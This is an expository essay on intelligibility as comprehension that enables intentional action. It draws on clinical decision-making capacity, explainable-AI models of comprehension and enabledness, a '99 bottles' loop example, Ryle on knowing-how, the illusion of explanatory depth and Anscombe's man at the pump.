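# Intelligibility as comprehension that enables intentional action

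## What intelligibility and agency mean

A thing is intelligible to a person, in one sense of the word, when she understands it well enough to form an intention about it and carry that intention out. Knowing facts about it is not enough. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her kidneys are failing and that dialysis would help. The patient can repeat this accurately to a nurse, but when the nurse asks what she wants to do, she has no answer, because she cannot connect the information with her job, her family or her appointment next Tuesday. Agency, broadly, is the capacity to act on purpose, and this patient does not yet have much agency over her treatment, although she knows the facts. Philosophers of action want to know what she lacks, as do teachers, doctors and designers of computer systems, who explain things in the hope of helping people act.

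Clinicians who must judge whether a patient can make her own decisions distinguish understanding from appreciation. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) describes an influential model by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, which has four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, and reasoning with it. The kidney patient understands the information but does not appreciate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, appreciation requires her at least to believe that the information applies to her.

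Understanding and appreciation can be impaired separately, though perhaps not often. In one study that Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed, of 92 psychiatric inpatients with major depression, 5 showed impaired understanding and 11 showed impaired appreciation, while most did well on all the abilities tested. These numbers are uncertain, partly because the reviewers think measurement problems are likely. Tests also differ in how they define appreciation. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of the tests in use, finds that some count a patient as appreciating her situation if she acknowledges the illness, while others assess whether she can anticipate the consequences of her decision. It is clearer why impaired appreciation matters. Hindmarch and colleagues recount the case of John Smith, a man with treatable respiratory failure and severe depression who refused treatment and died without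 anyone having tried to treat the depression. Leeman argued in 1999 that being able to restate the consequences of refusing was not enough, and that Smith's doctors needed to find out whether he could consider what those consequences meant for him.

### The terms

Most writers use "understanding" for several different things. In explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems comprehensible to people, *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of understanding, comprehension and enabledness. Comprehension is knowing that something is so and why, in a form the person can state. A patient comprehends dialysis if she can say that a machine will do the filtering her kidneys no longer do. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something, which people show by doing it in new circumstances.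 The patient is enabled if she can hear about a form of home dialysis for the first time and work out whether it would suit her.

A person's comprehension can be deeper than their ability to act, or the reverse, and Buschmeier and colleagues arrange the shallow and deep combinations in a four-field model. One of their examples is a person who knows a great deal about hand spinning, including wheels, fibres and twist, but cannot judge how fast to draw out the fibre. Appreciation, which the kidney patient lacked, fits awkwardly into this model because it is partly comprehension (that this is true of *me*) and partly an ability to decide. That is one reason to keep the medical case in view without treating it as a pure example of either.

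Power to act is also a separate matter. It consists of the options, authority and time a person has, regardless of what she knows. A patient who has chosen dialysis but lives four hours from the nearest machine has limited power to act on that choice. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) make a similar distinction when they discuss accountability in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. They say that a person who must answer for a decision needs adequate understanding, as well as access to the evidence, the authority to decide and an opportunity to respond.

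An intentional action is something a person does for a reason, under a description she would accept. When the patient signs the consent form, she intentionally agrees to dialysis. She may also be using up the ward's last form, but not intentionally. She ordinarily knows what she is doing without having to watch herself do it, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called practical knowledge. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises Michael Bratman's account, in which intentions are commitments to courses of action that limit what a person continues to deliberate about. Once the patient has settled on dialysis, she stops weighing every alternative and starts working out which days she can get to the clinic.

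Practical judgement is judging what to do in a particular situation, as when a patient decides whether to start treatment before or after her daughter's wedding. Normative judgement is judging what is right, good, owed or justified, as when she concludes that the hospital owes her a second opinion. The two overlap a good deal, but she can be certain that she is owed a second opinion without knowing whether it is wise to ask for one today. The medical notion of capacity contains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a psychiatrist may testify about a person's abilities as a matter of fact, while a judge decides whether others ought to honour that person's choices.

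Meaningful agency is intentional action whose reasons the agent understands, can assess and can revise. The patient exercises it if she chooses dialysis in order to keep working and then, when the job ends, recognizes that her reason no longer applies and reconsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that philosophical theories of autonomy tend to disqualify too many ordinary decisions to be useful in a clinic. The same objection could apply here, because much of what people intentionally do out of habit or because someone told them to would not meet this standard.

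### Other uses of the word

"Intelligible" has several established uses, and the definition in terms of intention is not the most common. In the philosophy of action, the word usually describes an action that makes sense to the agent and to other people. *Misunderstandings and Difficulties in Making Sense of the Action* (Rivero-Obra, 2024) gives the example of an American student who arrives in the Spanish town of Buñol, knowing nothing of its August festival, the Tomatina, and gets hit by a tomato. She thinks it is an accident until the second and third tomatoes arrive. Since she cannot tell what is going on, she can do little more than hide behind her suitcase. If she starts hitting people with her bag, the participants may not understand her either. The student's confusion is close to the sense of intelligibility discussed here, because she cannot form much of a plan about a situation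 she does not comprehend. The participants' confusion is less close, because a person can act intentionally, knowing exactly what she is doing and why, even when everyone around her is baffled.

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible if scientists can work with it. His test, which carries over to this report, is what a suitably trained person can do with the theory, so the answer may differ between a physicist and a first-year student. Zhu and colleagues draw on de Regt when they make adequate understanding depend on the recipient, the object and the purpose. They add that what is true does not depend on the recipient, so an explanation that somebody finds satisfying can still be false.

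In computer science, an intelligible system is roughly one whose users can follow it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes explainable AI as a search for intelligible explanations of why a system behaves as it does. The definition draws on this use when it includes artefacts, along with theories and other people's actions, among the things a person may need to comprehend. It does not require the person to follow an artefact's inner workings, which would be far too demanding for many purposes.

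The definition is one of several proposals. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems in the field, lists the lack of clarity about what understanding is as an obstacle to progress. On the traditional view, only true explanations can provide understanding. Other views allow that some untrue explanations can too, and the manifesto reports no consensus about which view suits AI.

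### Intelligible to whom

The best argument for making intelligibility relative to a person and a purpose comes from *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020). The paper starts with reasoning that makes intelligibility seem like an optional extra that reduces accuracy. If M is the set of all models that might do some job, and I is the subset that people can follow, then the best model in I cannot outperform the best model in M. If I is much smaller than M, its best model will usually do worse.

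Zhou and Danks accept that a person sometimes wants only accuracy and then has no reason to care how the system works. They object that the argument treats accuracy as the only goal anyone could have. In their view, intelligibility is valuable only to the extent that it helps people achieve their goals, so people with different goals need different kinds of intelligibility.

Their running example is a face recognition system. Someone who runs photographs through it needs to know what an identification actually tells her, and under what conditions the system performs acceptably, so that she can leave it alone when the conditions are wrong. Zhou and Danks call this function-based intelligibility. Someone whom the system identifies has no use for most of that. She needs to know which features of her appearance, the surroundings or the camera made the difference, and what would have had to change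 for the system not to pick her out. This is difference-making intelligibility, and it is compatible with complete ignorance of the mechanism. A person may know that a system computes x² − y² from the inputs x and y without knowing whether it squares and subtracts or multiplies (x + y) by (x − y). (Engineers who want to alter the system do need to know such things, and for them Zhou and Danks reserve a third kind, which concerns the internal causal process.)

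Zhou and Danks offer a conceptual argument and no experiment, but the contrast is persuasive. A manual that served the operator perfectly could give the person in the photograph no useful information. They also concede that she might learn what made the difference but be unable to change it, because she doesn't control the state of the camera. In that case she lacks the power to act, and it would be misleading to call the system unintelligible to her.

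Their view is more permissive on two points than the definition given at the start. They hold that a system can be intelligible to someone who has merely learned from experience when to use it and could not say what she has learned. The definition requires that a person be able to state what she comprehends, so it would grant her only enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues would agree, since they treat comprehension as explicit and enabledness as at least partly tacit. It matters very little whether we call the system "intelligible" to such people, as long as it is clear that they exist and act successfully.

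Zhou and Danks argue that false beliefs can increase intelligibility. An operator with a slightly wrong idea of what the face recognition system does may still use it well if the error would show only in conditions she never meets, and the wrong idea may even be easier to work with. This seems right for simplifications that leave out irrelevant detail but doubtful as a general rule, because an operator seldom knows in advance which conditions she will meet, and enabledness shows in new circumstances. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, holding that a useful simplification must preserve the relationships relevant to its intended use.

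People often believe wrongly that they have understood something, and this belief does them no good. Zhou and Danks distinguish whether a system seems intelligible to someone from whether that person has what they need, and hospital studies show why the distinction matters. In *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot study, between 4% and 8% of patients reported poor understanding of what they had been told on leaving. The same paper cites Engel and colleagues, who found that 80% of emergency patients had deficits in understanding how to care for themselves at home and 79% in understanding when to come back. These were different patients in different places, so the way of asking cannot account for the whole gap, but it probably accounts for some of it. The patient is not always at fault. *CEdRIC*, a paper on educating patients during COVID-19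 triage, reports a 2011 finding by Vashi and Rhodes that 76% of patients received an explanation of their symptoms but only 34% received instructions on what to do if the symptoms got worse.

### Three claims about comprehension

The belief that comprehension is what makes people able to act contains at least three claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

According to the first, comprehending a thing is necessary for acting intentionally on it. The operator who has learned by experience when to trust her system, but cannot explain it, poses a problem for this claim. A defender can reply that she comprehends something about the system, for instance that it tends to fail at night, but this leaves open how little comprehension is enough.

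The second claim is that comprehension is sufficient to enable intentional action. The hand spinner who knows all about twist but cannot spin counts against it. A completely paralysed patient may have intact understanding, appreciation and reasoning but no way of signalling a choice. Her case does not obviously count against the claim, because she may know exactly how to decide. It refutes only the stronger claim that comprehension is sufficient for the action itself. The two claims are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes failures that come from a lack of power to act look like failures to understand.

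The third claim is that more comprehension brings more agency. It is the hardest to test, partly because "more agency" is not a single quantity. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of several capacities, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. Comprehension might improve a person's planning without changing her autonomy. There may also be thresholds. Hindmarch and colleagues point out that the abilities behind a medical decision vary by degree, but a patient is judged either to have capacity or not, so a patient who clearly has capacity gains no further right to decide by learning more about her condition.

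All three claims are about comprehension. If the second were about intelligibility instead, it would be nearly true by definition, because a thing counts as intelligible to a person only when they comprehend it well enough to act on an intention about it.

The word "grounds" is also ambiguous. To say that comprehension grounds agency may mean that it causes agency, or that it is part of what agency is. A night's sleep, for example, helps someone drive well, whereas steering is part of driving. Buschmeier and colleagues use both senses. They call deep comprehension together with deep enabledness a "prerequisite" for agency, and elsewhere write that a high degree of the two "is agency". *Active Inference* (2026) is closer to the second sense because it includes explainability in its definition of agency, which requires an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and causally explained by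 her mental states. But her mental states may explain an action that she could not explain herself.

The definition of meaningful agency above requires the agent to grasp her own reasons, so comprehension of those reasons is part of meaningful agency by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition leaves open how well she must understand the thing she is acting on. A driver can grasp, weigh and revise her reasons for going to Leeds without knowing how an engine works. If understanding the engine matters to her agency, it probably does so as a cause, by widening what she can do when the car breaks down. Researchers could test this by explaining engines to some drivers and not to others.

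## Comprehending a program and being able to change it

A computer program is a convenient thing on which to test the link between comprehension and action. A person can say what it does, change it, and see at once whether the change worked. Buschmeier and colleagues use a short program that prints the counting song "99 bottles". It contains a while-loop, which is a set of instructions that the computer repeats as long as some condition holds. In ordinary English the program goes like this:

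1. Set the counter to 99.
2. As long as the counter is above 0, repeat steps 3 to 7.
3. Print the counter, then "bottles of liquid on the wall".
4. Print the counter, then "bottles of liquid".
5. Print the line about one bottle falling.
6. Subtract 1 from the counter.
7. Print the counter, then "bottles of liquid on the wall".

The computer checks the condition in step 2 before every round. In the ninety-ninth round the counter drops from 1 to 0, so the next check fails and the song ends.

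A learner with shallow comprehension can say that the program prints the song, that steps 3 to 7 repeat, and that "above 0" is the condition for repeating them. With deep comprehension, she can also explain how the condition and the steps affect each other. Step 6 changes the number that the computer tests in step 2, so without it the song would never end. She may notice that the program prints "1 bottles". She can see other uses for the construction, such as requesting a file over a bad connection until all of it has arrived.

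Shallow enabledness lets a learner make small changes, and Buschmeier and colleagues list starting at 77, going down by 2 each time, and stopping early. If the counter goes down by 2 from 99, it runs through the odd numbers to 1. Since 1 is still above 0, the computer begins another round and finishes the song with "-1 bottles of liquid on the wall". A learner can easily make this change without being able to predict the result.

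Repairing "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness. The error occurs three times, in the last line of the verse that begins with 2 and in the first two lines of the verse that begins with 1. An obvious repair is to change the condition to "above 1" and write out the final verse separately with the word "bottle". That removes only two of the three errors. The verse that begins with 2 still ends in "1 bottles", because the computer lowers the counter before it prints the last line. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest rearranging lines and combining several while-loops. One version that works has a loop for all the verses down to 3, another that runs once for the verse beginning with 2 and has "bottle" in its last line, and another that runs once for the final verse. To find it, the learner must know that the counter changes in the middle of a verse, and she must also know how to rewrite a loop. (Mistakes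 of this size are easy to make. Buschmeier and colleagues' own description has the loop running while the counter is greater than 1, although their code has 0.)

### The four fields

Crossing the two types of understanding with the two levels gives four fields, and Buschmeier and colleagues place a programmer in each.

| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow comprehension** | A novice who can make a loop run exactly three times but cannot write a condition that depends on changing values | An experienced, self-taught programmer who gets conditions right without formal training in logic |
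| **Deep comprehension** | A programmer who fully grasps when the loop stops but cannot write it recursively, as a procedure that calls itself | A programmer who writes the right condition with ease and applies the theory of loops in doing so |

The boundaries are not sharp, and what counts as deep depends on the subject and the goal. A first-year student's deep knowledge of loops may be shallow for someone who designs programming languages. The self-taught programmer is an odd example, since Buschmeier and colleagues add that she can easily give reasons for the condition she has written, which sounds much like comprehension.

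Their example from grammar is clearer. A native English speaker uses "I am leaving" and "I leave at six every day" correctly but cannot explain why she chose one form over the other. She has deep enabledness with shallow comprehension. A student of English who knows exactly how the present progressive works but cannot produce it in conversation has deep comprehension with shallow enabledness, like the expert on hand spinning who cannot spin.

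Buschmeier and colleagues think that both mixtures are rare, because comprehension and enabledness each improve the other. A novice who tinkers with the bottle program begins to see what the condition does, and learning more about loops helps the novice make better changes. The researchers even claim that deep enabledness requires deep comprehension, which is hard to reconcile with the native speaker. They could reply that their model covers only what people learn from explanations, and that she learned the progressive as a small child without having it explained. That restriction is reasonable, but it leaves the model unable to support the general claim that people must comprehend a thing to act on it skilfully.

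Comprehension can also decline as skill grows. A driving instructor explains every step to a learner, who after some years performs the steps as a single routine she can no longer easily describe. Highly proficient bilinguals also become unaware of the rules by which they switch languages. By contrast, a person who cannot program may get a script to run by copying commands and asking colleagues, and may even do it again under slightly different conditions, without comprehending any more than before. Buschmeier and colleagues expect her progress to stop at some point, because choosing whom and what to ask already requires some understanding of the problem. Experiments on people who write code with AI assistants are relevant to that prediction.

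Their account of agency is less settled. They call deep comprehension and deep enabledness a prerequisite for it, but in one place they require only a mid to high degree of both. A programmer who repairs "1 bottles" slowly, with a reference book open, would have agency under the looser requirement but probably not under the stricter one. Either requirement is very demanding when applied to language. They say a competent speaker has agency only if she can also justify her choice of words by reference to grammar.

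This seems too strict. A woman can say "I'm leaving" at a party without understanding the grammar, just as the driver can get to Leeds without understanding her engine. The grammar would matter a great deal if the woman wanted to teach English. So how much a person must understand to exercise agency depends on what they are trying to do.

### Knowing how and knowing truths

If the learner cannot repair the loop, telling her more about it may not help. The philosopher Ryle (1946) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that knowing how to do something does not consist of knowing truths about it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly.

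Ryle argued that the opponent might not see that a maxim was the right one, or how to apply it, even if it came to mind at the right moment. Giving him a further truth about when to apply the maxim leaves the same difficulty, since he can apply that truth stupidly too. Ryle was replying to the objection, which someone who thinks that skill consists in knowing truths might make, that the opponent failed to think of the right maxim in time.

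Ryle turned this into a regress argument. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person first considers some truth about how to act. Considering is itself something people do well or badly, so to be intelligent it would need an earlier act of considering, which would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. He added that there is a gap between considering a rule and carrying it out. Whatever bridges the gap must both respond to the rule and produce behaviour, so on the view he opposed it has to combine theory and practice, which that view keeps apart. If we divide it into a part that considers and a part that acts, the same gap opens between the two parts.

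He borrowed another case from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as one more premise and still does not see that the conclusion follows. A programming teacher can get into the same position by pointing out that step 6 comes before step 7, and then adding that this affects the verse beginning with 2. The pupil may write both remarks down correctly and still not know what to change.

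Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct the regress. One reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* depends on the premise that a person must contemplate a truth to use her knowledge of it. That premise is doubtful, because someone who reaches for the light switch in her own kitchen uses her knowledge of where it is without thinking about it. If people can use what they know without first contemplating it, this version of the regress never starts. The chess player remains a problem, though, because he does plenty of contemplating and it does not help him.

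The best-known reply to Ryle is *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson 2001), which argues that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On this view, as *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". The last condition is needed because Hannah might point at a cyclist and know that what he is doing is a way for her to ride, yet fall off when she tries it. To know how to ride, she must think of that way of riding as someone able to do it would.

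Critics doubt that this addition explains anything. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives the example of a player who knows that she should kick the ball in a certain way but doesn't know how to score a goal. Rusu names Stephen Schiffer as the most notable critic of the idea that a practical mode of presentation makes up the difference. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, raises the same difficulty about swimming and argues that appealing to such modes cannot solve it. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, answers that the difficulty comes from a false picture of facts as things we merely contemplate, when in his view knowledge of a fact can be directly involved in action. Even if he is right about this, he still has to explain why one person's knowledge of a fact enables her to swim when another person's knowledge of it does not, and the word "practical" is more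 a label for that difference than an explanation of it.

A programming teacher does not have to wait for this debate to be settled, because on either view a learner can have comprehension without enabledness, or enabledness without comprehension. Comprehension, as defined here, takes a form that the person can state. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right and the learner who repairs the loop knows a fact about how to repair it, she may know it in a way that she cannot put into words. Another learner may be able to state everything there is to state about the loop and still not know that fact in the same way.

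### Whether understanding why is an ability

The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), challenges the division made so far between comprehension as a grasp of truths and enabledness as a matter of abilities. She argues that understanding why something is so means having a kind of intellectual know-how. Someone who understands why the program prints "1 bottles" can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can work out from the code that the error will occur, and work back from the error to its cause. She can also do these things for similar cases, such as a calendar that announces "1 days left". A pupil whose teacher has told him that step 4 prints "bottles" whatever the number is may know why the error occurs but be unable to explain the calendar's error. Hills has also applied her account to people who accept moral views on trust.

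Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How* (2018), agrees that abilities like these are part of understanding why, but denies that they make it a kind of know-how. She thinks they are the kind of cognitive abilities that ordinary knowledge of facts also involves, not the practical abilities we associate with knowing how to do something. For example, someone who knows that the chemist closes at six can conclude that it will be shut at seven and tell a neighbour so, but we would not normally call this a skill. If Sullivan is right, Hills needs another reason to think that understanding why is more than knowledge.

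Sullivan's objection to the general inference from abilities to know-how is a good one, but it does less to explain the pupil with the calendar, who has the relevant knowledge and cannot extend it. That case matters for the four-field model because people show enabledness by coping with new circumstances. If understanding why includes coping with new cases, then deep comprehension always includes some intellectual enabledness, though someone who has it might still be unable to write the code.

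Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, tie understanding even more closely to performance. They characterise a person's or machine's understanding of something by all its responses to relevant inputs. A "verifier" decides which inputs are relevant and judges the responses. In one example, Bob cannot explain or recognise safe driving, but he follows the prompts of his car's safety system and has an excellent record. Zhang and colleagues prefer to say that Bob understands safe driving in relation to an aid, rather than simply that he does or doesn't understand it, and they treat Bob without the system as a different case. They admit that verifiers make mistakes. Someone who cannot tell English from French might watch a chatbot handle French and conclude that it understands English. A teacher who knows little about loops could similarly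 misjudge whether a student understands them.

### Knowledge that people do not use

Psychologists and teachers call knowledge inert when a person has it but does not apply it where it would help. Buschmeier and colleagues trace the term to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1929, and use it to explain how deep comprehension can leave a person with shallow enabledness. Ryle gave the example of a man who can recite a memorised list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. When told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, the man cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle called this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession", and thought we would deny that the man still knew the distance from Oxford to Henley at all.

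Buschmeier and colleagues take several explanations of inert knowledge from a 1996 review by Renkl and colleagues. A person may be able to apply what she knows but see no benefit in doing so. Or she may have learned the facts without the practice that turns them into usable routines, or without learning when they apply. For example, a student who has studied learning strategies may blame his trouble at school on poor motivation when the problem is his learning strategy. Theorists of situated cognition do not regard any of this as a defect, because they think knowledge is tied to the situations in which people acquire it. These explanations call for different remedies. More practice writing loops will not help a student who can already write them but sees no reason to use them.

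Written records can also lack conditions of use. In *The TripleA Principle*, Vogt, Frühstückl and Alamenciak (2026) discuss databases for ecological restoration. A database may state that increased salinity inhibits the establishment of mangroves, but a reader can't tell from this whether it does so at a particular site. An anatomical database may define a cell nucleus by its membrane and contents, but a student at a microscope needs to know what a nucleus looks like, which varies with the type of microscope.

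Vogt and colleagues call knowledge actionable when people can learn from it what they can do, whether they can do it reliably in their own situation, and how well past experience supports that judgement. They ask that a database supply what a procedure needs (actionability), state the conditions under which the procedure works (applicability), and record where the procedure has succeeded and failed (auditability). A restoration worker might then learn that the water conditions at her site fall just outside the range in which anyone has recorded success.

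The proposal addresses one cause of inert knowledge quite directly, though it is a conceptual framework that has yet to be evaluated. Ryle's argument suggests a limit to it, because a condition of use is one more truth, and somebody still has to judge whether the mangrove swamp in front of her meets it. Vogt and colleagues accept something close to this when they allow that part of the judgement may rest on experience that nobody can fully write down.

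### How people rate their own comprehension

A learner who knows that she lacks comprehension can ask for help, but Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* that people often do not know when they lack it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a 7-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, work. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Participants gave lower ratings after explaining than before, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

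In the usual form of the task, as *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes it, people re-rate each item immediately after explaining it, so the attempt to explain is enough to lower the rating, even without reading an expert's account. The size of the illusion depends on what people are rating. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures, such as how to cook pasta, much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. The difference fits the suggestion by Buschmeier and colleagues that people misjudge their comprehension more often than their enabledness.

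One explanation is that people answer a different question from the one the researchers meant. Someone asked how well she understands how a ballpoint pen works may think of writing with it. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this idea with 329 undergraduates, who rated their understanding of 41 devices on a 7-point scale. Half saw each device whole, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed. Ratings averaged 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and were higher for the whole version of every device except a spray bottle. In a second experiment, which used no pictures, true-or-false questions about mechanisms also produced lower ratings than questions about use.

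Mistaking the ability to use a thing for knowledge of how it works therefore explains some of the overconfidence, but probably not all of it. Rozenblit and Keil taught their participants what a mechanistic explanation was before asking for any ratings. They also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides, where this mistake can't arise because there is nothing to use. The illusion seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Zemla and Corral measured participants' ratings but not their knowledge, so their experiment does not show which group judged itself more accurately.

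For most purposes the gaps do no harm. Zemla and Corral cite work by Rebecca Lawson, who found that most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. Hannah may be one of them, and she can still ride to work. The gaps matter when people rely on knowledge they don't have. Access to other people's knowledge seems to make this more likely, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI will increase the illusion, because people think they know what they can easily look up. People can also overrate their practical abilities. In one study that Zemla and Corral describe, participants who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". People probably judge their ability to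 carry out a procedure accurately when they have done it many times.

A learner saying that she understands the loop is therefore weak evidence that she does. It is better to ask her to explain it, or to predict what happens if the counter goes down by 2.

### Limits of the model

Buschmeier and colleagues support their conceptual model with research on learning, but not with an experiment of their own. Some of its claims would be hard to test. They say that comprehension can be observed only through what people can do, such as summarising or answering questions, and that these abilities are also signs of enabledness. If so, a researcher who finds comprehension and enabledness rising together may have measured the same thing twice. She would need separate tests, perhaps asking the learner to explain the loop aloud and to make a repair without speaking, but both tests would still draw on much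 of the same knowledge.

In the model, understanding is also a kind of knowledge. Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers disagree, but set the debate aside because they consider the differences "marginal at best". That may well be true for teaching someone to program, but the model's implications for people who are wrong are less clear. Buschmeier and colleagues accept that understanding is not always factual, and note that a novice who experiments with the loop may form an incorrect theory of it. A detailed, well-organised but false theory does not obviously belong in any of the four fields, since it might be deep in structure and still lead her to the wrong repair.

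The claim about agency has a larger gap. Suppose a junior programmer comprehends the bottle program completely and has worked out the version with three loops, but only her manager may change the code, and he wants to keep "1 bottles". She has everything the model requires for agency, but she lacks the power to correct the error. Buschmeier and colleagues concede that their account neglects the social setting of explanations, and add that agency includes being able to overcome discrimination that society and technology have entrenched. But neither comprehension nor enabledness, however deep, includes permission to change the code.

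## Anscombe's man at the pump and knowing what one is doing

A programmer who repairs the bottle song needs to comprehend the loop. She also knows, without checking what her hands are doing, that she is repairing a song. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, treated this knowledge of one's own action as essential to acting intentionally.

Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody has put a slow poison in the source, and nobody will notice its effects until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are party chiefs and their families. The chiefs are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that better people will govern if they die, and has told the man at the pump about both the poison and the calculation. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract,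 his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, where the shadow looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. Anscombe asks what he is doing.

Many descriptions of what the man is doing are true, but on Anscombe's view he is performing only one action. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay that reprints the passage, also gives her simpler case of a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Yet sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. An action is therefore intentional under some descriptions and not under others. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

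Anscombe finds the intentional descriptions by asking "Why?". Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three senses of this question. We may want to know the cause of something (why the lights went out), the evidence for it (why you think the cafeteria has chips today), or somebody's reason for doing it (why he walked out of the lecture). Only the last is Anscombe's question. Asked why he is moving his arm, the man says that he is working the pump. He is working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives his intention in doing what was previously described. Millgram compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls. But if we ask the man why he is beating out that rhythm, he replies that he didn't know he was, so the question does not apply.

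Suppose three men work the pump on different days. The first has not heard about the poison. The second has, but he says he doesn't care and is only doing his job. The third wants the party chiefs dead.

| True description | Does not know of the poison | Knows, but is only doing his job | Knows, and means to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving his arm | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Working the pump | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
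| Filling the cistern | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Poisoning the household | Not intentional | Not intentional | Intentional |
| Clicking out a rhythm | Not intentional | Not intentional | Not intentional |
| Contracting certain muscles | Not intentional | Not intentional | Not intentional |

All three men make the same movements, and all three poison the household. Because the first man doesn't know about the poison, his action is not intentional under the description "poisoning the household", but it is still intentional under other descriptions. The second man's case shows that knowing about an effect is not enough to make it intentional, because his answer gives no reason for poisoning anybody. This holds only if his answer is honest, and Anscombe did not think that people could settle what they intend just by announcing it. For example, someone sawing a plank in plain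 view could not plausibly say he didn't know he was sawing.

The second man may still be very much to blame. In a pamphlet against giving President Truman an honorary degree, which the Notre Dame essay also reprints in part, Anscombe argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. Someone who carefully attacks a munitions factory, certain that some innocent people will die, need not be a murderer, but he would be one if he were unscrupulous about the possibilities. So normative judgement depends on the descriptions available to the person judging. The first man at the pump cannot ask himself whether it is right to poison these people, because as far as he knows there is no poison. A soldier who thinks of his action only as a "targeted elimination" with "collateral damage" knows more than the first man, but has made the question easier to avoid.

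None of the three needs to understand how a pump raises water, just as the driver to Leeds doesn't need to understand her engine. If acting intentionally requires comprehension, the agent needs to comprehend only what she is doing, under the description in question, and what she is doing it for.

### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe used two lists to explain why practical knowledge is more than a report on oneself. A man goes round town buying what is on his shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical at the end. But if butter is on both lists and the basket contains margarine, the detective has made a mistake in his record, which he can correct by crossing out "butter". The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he can't correct it by changing his list.

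An intention is like the shopper's list in that when a person's action doesn't match it, the mistake is ordinarily in the action. (The list can also be at fault, for example if it includes something no shop in town sells.) And just as the shopper doesn't need to look in his basket to know what he is shopping for, the man at the pump doesn't need to watch his arm to know he is pumping. Speaks explains knowledge without observation as knowledge that does not rest on any separate sensation, such as a tingle from which one might work out that one's knee is bent. He contrasts it with the case of a physiotherapy patient who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She knows that her arm is going round, but it would make no sense to ask her what she is doing it for.

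The comparison with a shopping list raises a difficulty, because a list can be good even if the shopper buys nothing on it, but nobody can know something that isn't so. If the pipe has burst, the man at the pump doesn't know that he is filling the cistern, since he isn't filling it. Anscombe raises the problem with a man who directs a project without being able to see it, and asks how he can know what is going on if nobody carries out his orders. Many readers have taken her to mean that practical knowledge is in some way independent of what happens. Özaltun argues that this is a misreading and that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens. That reading keeps the ordinary meaning of "knowledge", but it means that the man's claim to know he is filling the cistern depends on pipes he can't see. Limiting practical knowledge to what he is trying to do would avoid the problem, but would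 make it much less interesting.

Speaks accepts for the sake of argument that people who act intentionally always know, without observation, what they are doing and why, but he thinks this knowledge does not make the action intentional. If someone asks how I know without looking that I am walking to the refrigerator, the natural answer is that I am doing it on purpose, so the intention seems to explain the knowledge. This matters for the claim that comprehension grounds agency, because a necessary connection between two things does not establish which of them grounds the other, or whether some third thing grounds both.

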